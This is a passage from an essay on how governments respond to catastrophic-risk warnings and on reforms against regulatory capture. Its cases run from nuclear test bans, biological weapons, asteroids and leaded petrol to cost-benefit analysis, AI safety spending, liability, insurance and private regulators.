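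Teller urged the Senate to reject even this, saying that it would hold back missile defence. The director of Los Alamos, the older of the two main weapons laboratories, supported the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, accepted it on four conditions: a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing and better detection of Soviet tests. President Kennedy promised all four in writing, much as Congress later reassured supporters of land-based missiles by setting a legal minimum for their number. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

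The United States carried out about 700 more nuclear tests between the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and 1992, when it stopped testing. That was roughly twice as many as before the treaty. France and China did not sign, and China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980. The treaty removed most of a health risk that parents could understand, but it did little to slow weapons development or make nuclear war less likely. Politicians wanted an agreement because the public was angry, and most of the people who designed and commanded the weapons accepted it because it still allowed underground tests.

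Rivalry explains part of this outcome too. Each side accepted a limit once the other did, and only where it could check that the other was complying. But the Joint Chiefs' conditions also guaranteed work for the laboratories, which had nothing to do with checking Soviet behaviour.

### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

The US Army had developed biological weapons since the Second World War, mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Few Americans knew enough about the programme to object, and the main organised opposition came from scientists. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, helped to gather about 5,000 signatures for a petition to President Johnson in 1967. In March 1968, some 6,000 sheep fell ill or died near an Army testing ground in Utah. The cause was nerve gas, a chemical weapon, but the scandal led Congress to ask about biological weapons as well.

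President Nixon ordered a review of the US biological weapons programme in 1969. Its participants doubted that the weapons were useful, since they acted slowly and unpredictably and the United States could already retaliate with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons might also give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep an offensive option, but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, favoured giving it up. That November Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, keeping only defensive research. Part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research centre.

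Nixon's decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons but doesn't provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that Soviet scientists developed germs that were more virulent and more resistant to treatment, and that the programme ended in 1992.

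One motive for the programme was suspicion of the United States, since some Soviet officials thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick. A special interest inside the state also supported the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, persuaded the leadership that modern genetics could produce new weapons, and the programme brought money to a field long neglected in Soviet science.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, a biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, found this explanation plausible in the 1980s, but he later led the research team that showed the anthrax had spread through the air from the laboratory. If such an expert could be misled for years, diplomats had little chance of detecting a violation by ordinary means.

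Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system to enforce the ban on biological weapons, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. US officials said that inspections would expose defence secrets and confidential business information without catching determined cheats. American drug companies had also opposed routine visits to their plants, which would have burdened them in a way the original ban had not.

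### An asteroid survey that nobody opposed

Asteroids are a natural danger, but the search for them is a useful comparison because no industry profits from leaving them undiscovered. In Wilson's terms, the search is an example of majoritarian politics. In 1992 a NASA report to Congress proposed a systematic search, and two years later astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter. In 1998 NASA accepted a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects more than a kilometre wide within ten years. It reached the goal about three years late.

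Progress on smaller asteroids has been much slower. In 2005 Congress gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of those wider than 140 metres, which could destroy a city. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* puts the share found at 43% and says the search would take another 30 years at the current rate. Particle News' *NASA Warns 15,000 Medium Near-Earth Asteroids Remain Untracked* reports a newer NASA tally of 11,493 found out of an estimated 25,000, or 46%.

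NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to speed up the search by detecting the heat of dark asteroids. UCLA, whose astronomer Amy Mainzer leads the mission, once gave its launch date as 2026. But in May 2026 the telescope was still in assembly and testing, with launch no earlier than September 2027, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026). The mission should reach the 90% target within ten years, about two decades after the deadline that Congress set. NASA showed in 2022 that hitting an asteroid with a spacecraft can change its path, but nobody has a spacecraft ready to deflect one.

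A lack of money explains most of the delay. Congress set the 2005 target without providing enough to meet it, and in 2022 NASA proposed cutting the telescope's next budget from a planned $170 million or so to about $40 million, partly to pay for other missions. Those missions had their own scientists and contractors. But nobody was trying to stop the government from acting, and the delay looks mostly like the neglect of public goods that Andrew Leigh described.

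### Leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol made engines run more smoothly. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold it as "Ethyl", a name that left out the word "lead" (Multinational Monitor, 1990). Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning in 1924. The US Surgeon General held a conference the next year, and his committee found no good grounds for a ban but called for more research. The industry paid for most of that research for the next four decades.

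In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. His warning helped end the use of lead in petrol, but carmakers' need for unleaded fuel did more. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhausts, and lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean them. General Motors, which had sold its stake in the lead additive maker Ethyl in 1962, wanted unleaded fuel. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol. Ethyl sued and lost, but the ban on leaded petrol for American road vehicles did not take full effect until 1996.

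### Comparing the cases

The table's last column shows the number of years from a prominent warning to the first major limit or, for asteroids, the first search target.

| Case | Size of the losing interest | Substitutes | Visibility of harm | Checking compliance | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | About $1 billion a year in sales | Known but expensive | Low until the ozone hole | Easy from air samples | 13 (1974–1987) |
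| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Two large US laboratories and their Soviet counterparts | Underground tests | High, through fallout in milk and teeth | Easy from a distance | 9 (1954–1963) |
| US biological weapons | One small Army programme | Nuclear weapons | Low until the sheep deaths | Very hard | 2 (1967–1969) |
| Asteroids | None | Not needed | Low, apart from the Jupiter impacts | Easy, from public catalogues | 6 (1992–1998) |
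| Leaded petrol | A few additive makers, and refiners | Available but dearer | Low | Easy, by testing fuel | 48 (1925–1973) |

Counting from a different warning would change some of these numbers. Scientists had feared germ weapons long before 1967, for example. But leaded petrol would be the slowest case from almost any starting point, even though refiners had other ways to improve their fuel. So a substitute was not enough to bring about a ban while the companies that preferred lead controlled most of the evidence about its effects.

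Being able to check compliance seems to matter more for keeping an agreement than for reaching one. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention with no means of enforcing it, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. Bans that were easier to check fared better. The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests held among the countries that signed it, and outsiders caught the largest known violation of the CFC ban within a few years.

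### Whether the opposition lost or withdrew

In most of these cases, organised interests seem to have stopped objecting before the government acted. DuPont had accepted a limit on CFCs a year before the Montreal Protocol, and the Joint Chiefs had their four promises before the Senate voted on the test ban. This order doesn't necessarily mean that governments were waiting for the objections to stop, because a company that expects to lose will often drop its opposition shortly before the law passes so that it can influence the details. DuPont did roughly this, and without the threat of an American law it might have gone on selling CFCs for years.

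Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons best distinguishes the two views. The Joint Chiefs still objected when he made the decision, and they received no new weapon in return, so the case is evidence that a government can act against an organised interest. It is a limited guide to other cases, though, because the programme was small, the defence secretary supported renunciation, and no major company depended on the weapons.

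The Ethyl company was a tougher opponent. It fought the EPA's rules in court and lost. Its defeat shows that a government can also overrule an industry that is still resisting, but in this case car makers, a much larger industry, needed the unleaded fuel. The climate bill of 2009, by contrast, threatened several large industries at once and never passed the Senate.

No government in these cases imposed a heavy loss on a large industry that stayed united. Governments succeeded when the losing group was small, when they could offer it something else to do, or when another industry wanted the change. Campaigners and scientists still mattered because they made it harder to do nothing and gave companies such as DuPont a reason to look for a way out. Maxwell and Briscoe advise regulators to look for companies that would gain from a rule and recruit them as allies. They warn that this would be harder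 for climate change, where the costs of action are concentrated and the benefits are widely spread.

### Which cases reach the history books

The ozone treaty is famous because it worked, and people who want a treaty on another danger often study it for that reason. Historians rarely write about warnings from the same decade that officials ignored. A fairer test of how often governments act on warnings would list every serious warning that scientists gave them in one year, such as 1975, and follow each one whether or not it led to anything. Baumgartner and colleagues chose their lobbying issues at random to avoid a similar bias toward well-known cases.

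Even a complete list would leave out the worst failures, because nobody would survive to record them. Suppose a civilisation faces ten dangers, each of which would destroy it unless governments acted in time, and governments have an 80% chance of doing so each time. The civilisation has about an 11% chance of surviving all ten. If it survives, its historians will count ten successes out of ten, the same record they would see if governments had a 99% chance of acting in time.

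This bias is weak for leaded petrol or fallout, because plenty of people would have survived to record a government's failure to act. It is much stronger for an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had to estimate the chance of the worst biological disasters from surveys, earlier risk assessments and simple models, because history contains no examples.

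## Proposed reforms inside government

Governments banned CFCs and atmospheric nuclear tests partly because the groups that stood to lose were small or had alternatives. Reformers have proposed ways to make safety depend less on such luck. Some proposals would require officials to count the lives a catastrophe would take, and others would give more influence to people who have no lobby.

### A duty to count the benefits of prevention

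US agencies have had to compare the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1981, but they seldom do so for catastrophic risks. A broader rule would require the government to adopt every measure against catastrophe whose expected benefits exceed its cost. This is meant to correct the neglect of benefits that are spread across many people. A gain of $30 each to 330 million people counts as about $10 billion in such an analysis, even if none of them lobbies for it.

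In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied this test to a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. About $300 billion of its $320 billion cost would go to pandemic measures, such as prototype vaccines and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. They rounded the total up to $400 billion.

Their calculation uses the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group of people would pay to prevent an average of one death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $7 million, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021. A global catastrophe here is an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Forecasters expect the world's population to stay below 9 billion until 2035, so such an event before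 then would kill at least five in nine people.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a global catastrophe within a century | 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) | At least 17% |
| Chance within a decade | Same risk in every decade | 1.85% |
| An average American's chance of dying in one this decade | 5/9 × 1.85%, less deaths from other causes | About 1% |
| American lives saved if the package cuts the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
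| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit comes after ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Net gain | $646 billion − $400 billion | $246 billion |

The first row uses estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The net gain depends directly on the assumption that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, not on these estimates, which are guesses. The package is worth its cost only if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.06 points, which is a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe this decade. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the cost.

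A common objection is that the cautious version only just passes as a whole, so parts of it may fail. Suppose each half of the package costs $200 billion, but the better half cuts the risk by 0.08 points and the other by 0.02. The better half is worth $517 billion and the other $129 billion, so the government should fund only the better half. If the whole package instead cuts the risk by 0.5 points, split in the same proportions, both halves pass. The case for funding some of the package is therefore much stronger than the case for funding all of it.

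The case for the pandemic measures is the strongest because it does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. If such pandemics occur about once a century, that reduction amounts to preventing one in five.

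The test is harder to pass in smaller countries. A country with a fifth of America's population that valued each life at $2.5 million would gain only about $46 billion from the same package. It would have to share the cost with other countries, which would again give each an incentive to let the others pay.

Shulman and Thornley leave out the value of future generations. They think voters would reject a policy that treated the loss of those generations as overwhelmingly bad, because such a policy could demand huge sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. About 80% of the years of life their package would save belong to Americans already alive.

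An industry could defeat this duty just by persuading officials that a measure cuts the risk by 0.05 points instead of 0.1. Companies that sell vaccines or detection equipment have the opposite interest and may exaggerate what the package would achieve. The result also depends on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. At 2% a year instead of 7%, the same lives are worth $1.04 trillion. The Biden administration lowered the standard rate to 2% in 2023, and in 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the older rates of 3% and 7%.

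### What AI safety might be worth

Shulman and Thornley's package includes only about $10 billion for AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches far higher figures. He starts by valuing a life at $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than annual US output per person.

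In his main example, Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next decade. He also assumes that safety spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the optimal level of spending in the model is 15.8% of national output every year for ten years. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The optimal level averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

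The higher figures look too high on Jones's own assumptions. In his main example, spending a year's output, about $85,000 per person, cuts the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model appears to compare the cost of one year's spending with the safety that ten years of spending would buy.

A smaller figure is easier to defend because the spending would have to achieve much less to be worthwhile. In an article for Stanford, Gilson (2026) reported Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of its output, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk. At $10 million per life, ten years of this spending would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 0.09 percentage points, such as from 1% to 0.91%. Nobody knows whether it would reduce the risk by that much.

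*The Economics of p(doom)* gives another high estimate, that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to remove the danger completely, even if the risk is low. No real programme can guarantee complete removal.

AI companies could benefit from a large safety budget without making anyone safer. They employ many of the qualified researchers and could relabel ordinary product work as safety research. A government spending $310 billion a year would need its own experts to tell the difference.

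### Reviewing the decision not to act

Cost-benefit analysis can't help if officials never propose anything to analyse. In the United States, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) checks an agency's analysis only after the agency has drafted a rule. Livermore (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that relying on agencies to act first is especially harmful for catastrophic risks, which governments are more likely to worsen by doing nothing than by acting rashly.

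The law also makes inaction easier. An agency that issues a rule must gather evidence, take public comments and defend the rule in court, but judges almost never order an agency to write a rule it has neglected. Agencies want good relations with the companies they regulate, and some of their staff hope to work for those companies later. Responsibility for prevention is also scattered. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says that prevention in the United States falls to whichever agency knows the subject, and that these agencies' powers vary widely.

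Michael Livermore, a law professor, proposes a Catastrophic Risk Review. The president would order the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs to lead a search across the government for measures whose benefits exceed their costs. The public could suggest dangers to consider and ways to address them. Recommendations could include new rules, research funding or laws. The review would become a regular process once officials had dealt with the backlog.

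Two earlier experiments show that OIRA can push agencies to act. Under George W. Bush, it published a dozen letters urging agencies to consider specific measures, and one letter helped bring about trans fat labels on food. Under Barack Obama, agencies reviewed their existing rules and found several hundred changes expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore admits that these efforts may have taken staff away from better projects. The Obama review is also weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because companies had little reason to resist changes that saved them money.

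Special interests lobby OIRA too. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours strong regulation, studied ten years of OIRA's meetings with outsiders and reported in 2011 that about 65% of the participants represented industry and 12% represented public-interest groups. OIRA is also short of staff, so a president could defeat the review by not funding it. A hostile president could also use the office to limit new rules, as Trump did in 2025 when he told agencies to find ten rules to repeal for each one they issued.

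Publishing the review would be its best protection. If OIRA announced that a laboratory safety rule would bring $10 billion in benefits at a cost of $1 billion, and the responsible agency did nothing, a senator or journalist could expose that specific failure.

### The 2022 law that asked for a report

Congress has tried a milder approach, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced in June 2022. An article in Breaking Defense pointed out that the US government had never made a coordinated assessment of such risks. The act became law in December 2022 as part of a defence bill.

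The U.S. Code now requires the homeland security secretary to report on catastrophic risks within a year and then every ten years. Each report must include experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. The law also calls for plans to meet civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, though these plans wouldn't help prevent one.

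The first assessment came out about ten months late, in the autumn of 2024, going by the date in Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising for the next decade. They expected the dangers from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI to grow, and those from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay the same or fall. They had little confidence in any forecast for AI.

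Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities. Geological and astronomical records let them estimate that an asteroid about three kilometres wide hits the Earth roughly once in 10 million years. But the estimates they cited for the chance of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to over 80%, and they called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain. This was honest, but officials cannot use the assessment's figures for the main technological dangers in a calculation like Shulman and Thornley's.

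The assessment recommended more research, more international talks and plans for the dangers supported by good enough evidence. The law doesn't require anyone to follow these recommendations, and the next report isn't due until December 2033. The law also relies on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), whose future became uncertain soon afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026), Trump called in January 2025 for FEMA to be dissolved in its current form, and a council he set up to review the agency approved its final report in May 2026.

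An industry has little reason to fight a law that only requires a report. Such a law would be harder to ignore if it also required a cost-benefit estimate for each proposed measure and a public reply from the responsible agency, but it would probably attract more opposition.

### Offices for future generations

Some countries have appointed officials or created committees to speak for people who cannot yet vote. These offices are meant to resist both short-term electoral pressure and lobbies that benefit now from policies that cause harm later.

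Hungary gave its office the most power. Parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2007, and the first, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, took office the next year. He could investigate complaints, comment on bills and go to court over environmental damage. In 2012 the government folded his office into that of a general ombudsman, where the commissioner became a deputy with fewer staff and weaker powers. The commissioner for minorities was merged into the same office at the same time, so this looks more like a general attack on independent offices than a victory for polluters. Israel's parliament set up a similar commission in 2001 that could ask for time to comment on bills, but let it lapse in 2006.

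Wales has had a future generations commissioner since 2016, under a law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. These bodies must respond publicly to the commissioner's recommendations but can refuse to follow them. The best-known test was a proposed motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1.4 billion. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed the road, while business groups and a planning inspector supported it. First Minister Mark Drakeford rejected it in 2019. He cited environmental harm but said the cost alone would have been reason enough, so Howe's influence is hard to measure.

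Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and later made it permanent. Each term, the government produces a report on long-term issues, and the committee's 17 members respond to it. They seldom handle ordinary bills. The committee has made discussion of these issues routine, though its effect on particular laws is hard to trace.

The offices that could obstruct the government lost their powers, while the advisory ones survived. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the obvious strategy for a special interest would be to tolerate an adviser and attack anyone who can stop a project. The offices have also dealt mainly with the environment and public planning, so they provide almost no evidence about weapons, dangerous pathogens or AI.

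Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, warn that an official who cares about the future may still misunderstand which dangers threaten it. A commissioner for future generations would therefore need technical staff.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen members of the public, who hear from experts, discuss a question and vote on recommendations. Its members need no campaign donations and do not face re-election. Lobbyists also cannot spend years building relationships with them, because nobody knows in advance who will be chosen.

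Ireland held an assembly of 99 citizens from 2016 to 2018. In its best-known decision, 64% of the members who voted supported access to abortion for any reason, and 66% of voters in a referendum then chose to remove the constitutional ban. When the assembly considered climate change, 80% of its members said they would pay higher taxes on activities that emit a lot of carbon. Ordinary people can therefore accept a personal cost for a distant benefit, at least after hearing evidence for several days.

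An organised interest can still get a citizens' assembly's proposals weakened after the assembly has made them, as happened in France. In 2020 an assembly of 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on all but three of them unaltered. One proposal would have ended domestic flights where the train journey took less than four hours. After objections from Air France-KLM and some regions, the government cut the limit to two and a half hours. Assembly members later rated the government's handling of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

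In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp want such assemblies to examine policies on catastrophic risk and a wider group of citizens to approve them. They object that a small, unrepresentative group, with funding from technology billionaires, dominates the study of human extinction. The group's values then influence which dangers governments take seriously and which remedies they consider. Bostrom, for example, discusses surveillance of everyone on Earth but dismisses a halt to technological development as unrealistic.

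Cremer and Kemp argue that a diverse group can solve hard problems better than a uniform group of more able people, because its members make different mistakes. Voters should also be a safeguard, since they are unlikely to approve a policy that might kill many of them. Leaving decisions to a few officials is also dangerous. The threat of nuclear war helped justify giving the US president sole power to launch nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where governments had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size of the disaster.

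The argument from diversity is the weakest of these. Porter and Gibbons point out that a large group outperforms experts only if its members are reasonably competent, which voters often aren't on technical questions. An assembly can teach its members a good deal, but this gives great influence to whoever chooses the question and the expert witnesses. Secrecy is another obstacle, since an assembly on land-based missiles, for example, could not see the classified reasoning behind the 400 missiles the law requires.

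Citizens may also be too cautious. If an assembly rejected a nuclear reactor and coal plants supplied the electricity instead, more people would probably die. This safeguard is easier to justify for projects such as a new weapon or a dangerous virus experiment, where refusing permission seldom creates another large risk.

### Whether to experiment with other systems

Porter and Gibbons think democracy itself may be part of the problem. Like Stigler, they think voters have little reason to become informed, and they add that voters have little reason to correct their political prejudices. Politicians seeking re-election favour benefits that voters will see soon. Porter and Gibbons conclude that justice should not require every society to be a democracy, and that some should be free to experiment with other systems, such as giving more power to well-informed people or choosing lawmakers by lottery.

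They compare choosing a political system to betting on horses after seeing only one, which is limping. The others may be in worse condition, but the limp is a reason to doubt that this one will win. They don't claim to know that any other system would be safer. They would keep freedom of conscience and other basic liberties, and leave open whether other arguments for democracy should prevail.

The evidence that voters are short-sighted is mixed. Most Americans in surveys say they prefer disaster prevention to relief, so voters may care more about the future than Porter and Gibbons assume. Removing elections would not remove special interests. The Soviet Union had no competitive elections, yet its weapons designers and biologists won support for dangerous programmes. Giving experts more power could even help an industry, because many of the people who best understand AI or nuclear reactors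 work for the companies that build them.

No experiment could directly show which system prevents extinction, because extinction would leave nobody to compare the results. Porter and Gibbons would instead judge systems by how well they handle complicated long-term problems in general. A lottery is the easiest alternative to test this way, because a government can give a randomly chosen body limited powers without abolishing elections. Cremer and Kemp should also welcome that experiment.

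### Diagnosing capture and treating it

These reforms would not help a regulator that is failing for a reason other than capture. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts from a clear account of the public interest, so requiring regulators to publish cost-benefit analyses would make the test easier to apply.

Suppose an agency calculates that requiring air filters in virus laboratories would cost $1 million and bring $10 million in benefits, then drops the rule after private meetings with laboratory directors. The analysis indicates what would serve the public, and records of the meetings may show who caused the change. If the agency had instead dropped the rule because new tests showed that viruses rarely escape, the same records should clear it of favoring the laboratories.

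Carpenter and Moss prefer repairing a weakly captured regulator to abolishing it. One repair is to separate the job of promoting an industry from the job of regulating it. Another is to pay someone to argue for the public, as in Texas, where the Office of Public Insurance Counsel represents policyholders before the state's insurance regulator. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz studied such programmes for Carpenter and Moss's book and concluded that they can help prevent capture if they are well designed.

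A publicly funded advocate solves Olson's problem because taxes make everyone contribute. Three cents a year from each American would provide about $10 million for lawyers and engineers to challenge an industry's evidence. But the advocate's mandate has to be about safety, because an office meant to keep electricity bills low might oppose an expensive reactor improvement. Legislators could also cut the advocate's budget as soon as the office won an important case, much as Hungary's government weakened its commissioner.

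Cooling-off periods bar a departing official from lobbying former colleagues, or from working for a regulated company, for a year or more. They are meant to stop officials from favouring a future employer. The delay also gives an official's connections time to fade. Those connections are worth money. The economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office.

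A two-year ban does less to reduce the attraction of the job itself. If a company offers an official $500,000 a year more than she could earn elsewhere for the next ten years, she still stands to gain $4 million after waiting out the ban. Hopes of a private job don't always make officials lenient. A 2015 study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later joined firms defending the agency's targets had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show their skill. A much longer ban would remove more of the temptation, but the government would then struggle to hire the people it needs who understand advanced AI.

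## Proposed checks from outside: liability, insurance, auditors and campaign rules

A hostile government can undo most internal reforms by cutting a budget or merging an office. Other proposals depend less on any one official. Some would make companies pay for the harm they cause, and others would help outsiders find dangers and object to them.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that a company took too little care. Strict liability makes the company pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, so no official has to decide how much safety is enough, and lobbyists have less to influence. The company also has a reason to look for cheap precautions that a regulator might never think of.

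That reason weakens once the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The public's expected loss is $1 billion a year. But a court could take only the $10 billion, so the company's expected loss is $10 million a year. A safety system that halved the danger for $100 million a year would save the public $500 million a year but the company only $5 million, so the company would not buy it.

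If the law required insurance for the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year, and the safety system would cut it by $500 million, so the company would buy the system. However, no insurer could pay a claim that large, because even the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital between them in 2024. An insurer that could pay at most $50 billion would charge only for that much. By halving the risk, the system would then save the company about $30 million a year, including the reduced risk to its own assets, which is still too little to justify buying it.

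The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages after near misses to collect some of the money that a company couldn't pay after a disaster. Suppose the same carelessness also causes smaller accidents, with a 1 in 10 chance each year of one that does $50 million of damage. There would be about a hundred of these for every disaster. A court could divide the uncollectable $990 billion by a hundred and add $9.9 billion in punitive damages for each small accident. The company could barely afford that, and its expected costs would rise to about $1 billion a year, the same as the public's expected loss.

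American courts would probably reject such an award. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional, and this one would be 198 times the actual damages. A company facing such a bill would also have a strong motive to hide small accidents. Someone would also have to estimate how many near misses occur for each disaster, so the argument over the size of the risk would move from the ministry to the courtroom, where the company could again hire most of the experts.

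Dickinson defends ordinary tort law by arguing that legislators cannot gather the knowledge they would need to write good rules for a changing technology. General law also applies to everyone, so a favoured industry has less room to win an exemption. This is a good argument for harms that a defendant can afford, but it doesn't address the $990 billion that the defendant can't pay.

### The Price-Anderson Act

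The United States has required nuclear plants to carry insurance since 1957. At the time, private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, so the Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government coverage and capped liability at the combined $560 million. Congress meant the arrangement to last ten years but has repeatedly renewed it, most recently in 2024, when it extended the Act to 2065.

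Reactor owners have since replaced the government's share with a pool. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every owner in the country pays up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the total comes to roughly $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what else to provide for victims.

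Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners pay nothing to insure against larger losses. In 2023 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster, apart from dismantling the plant, at about ¥15 trillion, or roughly $100 billion. An American accident of that size would leave $84 billion uncovered. If the chance of such an accident were 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year, the free cover would be worth $840,000 a year per reactor, or $8.4 million if the chance were 1 in 10,000.

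Published estimates vary just as widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990. Two other economists corrected an error in Dubin and Rothwell's method and got about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of a new plant's electricity.

The American cap on nuclear liability probably matters less for safety than critics suggest. Japan put no limit on its nuclear companies' liability, and TEPCO still postponed its tsunami defences. After the Fukushima disaster, TEPCO couldn't pay the damages, so the state provided the money and took control of the company. Even without a legal cap, TEPCO could pay no more than its assets were worth. Victims might receive more from the $16 billion American pool than from unlimited claims against a single owner.

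Pooling liability has mixed effects on how carefully owners run their reactors. An owner whose reactor fails loses the reactor but pays the same $158 million per reactor as every other owner. Because they all pay, each owner also has a reason to watch the others. After Three Mile Island, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them privately. Unplanned shutdowns fell steeply over the next two decades. The political scientist Joseph Rees credited peer pressure for much of the improvement, though the NRC also tightened its rules, and owners feared that another accident would shut down the whole industry.

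A similar pool for AI would consist of a few rival companies, which would have to let one another inspect their most valuable secrets. By Olson's logic, so few companies could also easily organise to lobby for a low cap.

### Private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose requiring companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee. They argue that legislatures cannot turn their goals into technical requirements quickly enough, and that industry standards bodies can, but end up making value choices that the public should make.

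In their scheme, the government sets an outcome, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators then compete to find good ways to achieve it. A regulator of banks, for example, might build software to sample transactions and test the banks' AI systems automatically. A private regulator could also work in many countries, with a licence from each.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary oversight. Private bodies would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball would have these bodies oversee whole companies rather than individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and any threshold based on a model's size soon goes out of date. The bodies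 could also pass safety research between competitors that might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

Protection from lawsuits over a catastrophe is worth little to a company that the catastrophe would bankrupt anyway. In the earlier example, it would be worth at most $10 million a year. A developer would therefore join mainly to avoid ordinary claims over fraud or cyberattacks. If the certifier were lax, victims would have lost both the oversight and the right to sue.

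#### The credit-rating problem

Both schemes resemble the credit-rating system that failed in 2008. The US government's rules for banks and funds relied on ratings from a few agencies it recognised. But the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agency, and could try another if they disliked the rating. The official US inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

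Competition seems to have made this worse. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business from the two market leaders, the leaders' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well.

As a safeguard, Hadfield and Clark would have the government license and audit the private regulators, and judge them by whether they achieved the required outcomes. By contrast, US officials had little power to inspect rating agencies until 2007. Ball also promises safeguards against a "race to the bottom", and the government would authorise and oversee his certifiers. If certificates lapsed when the government withdrew a certifier's authorisation, developers would have a reason to avoid lenient certifiers.

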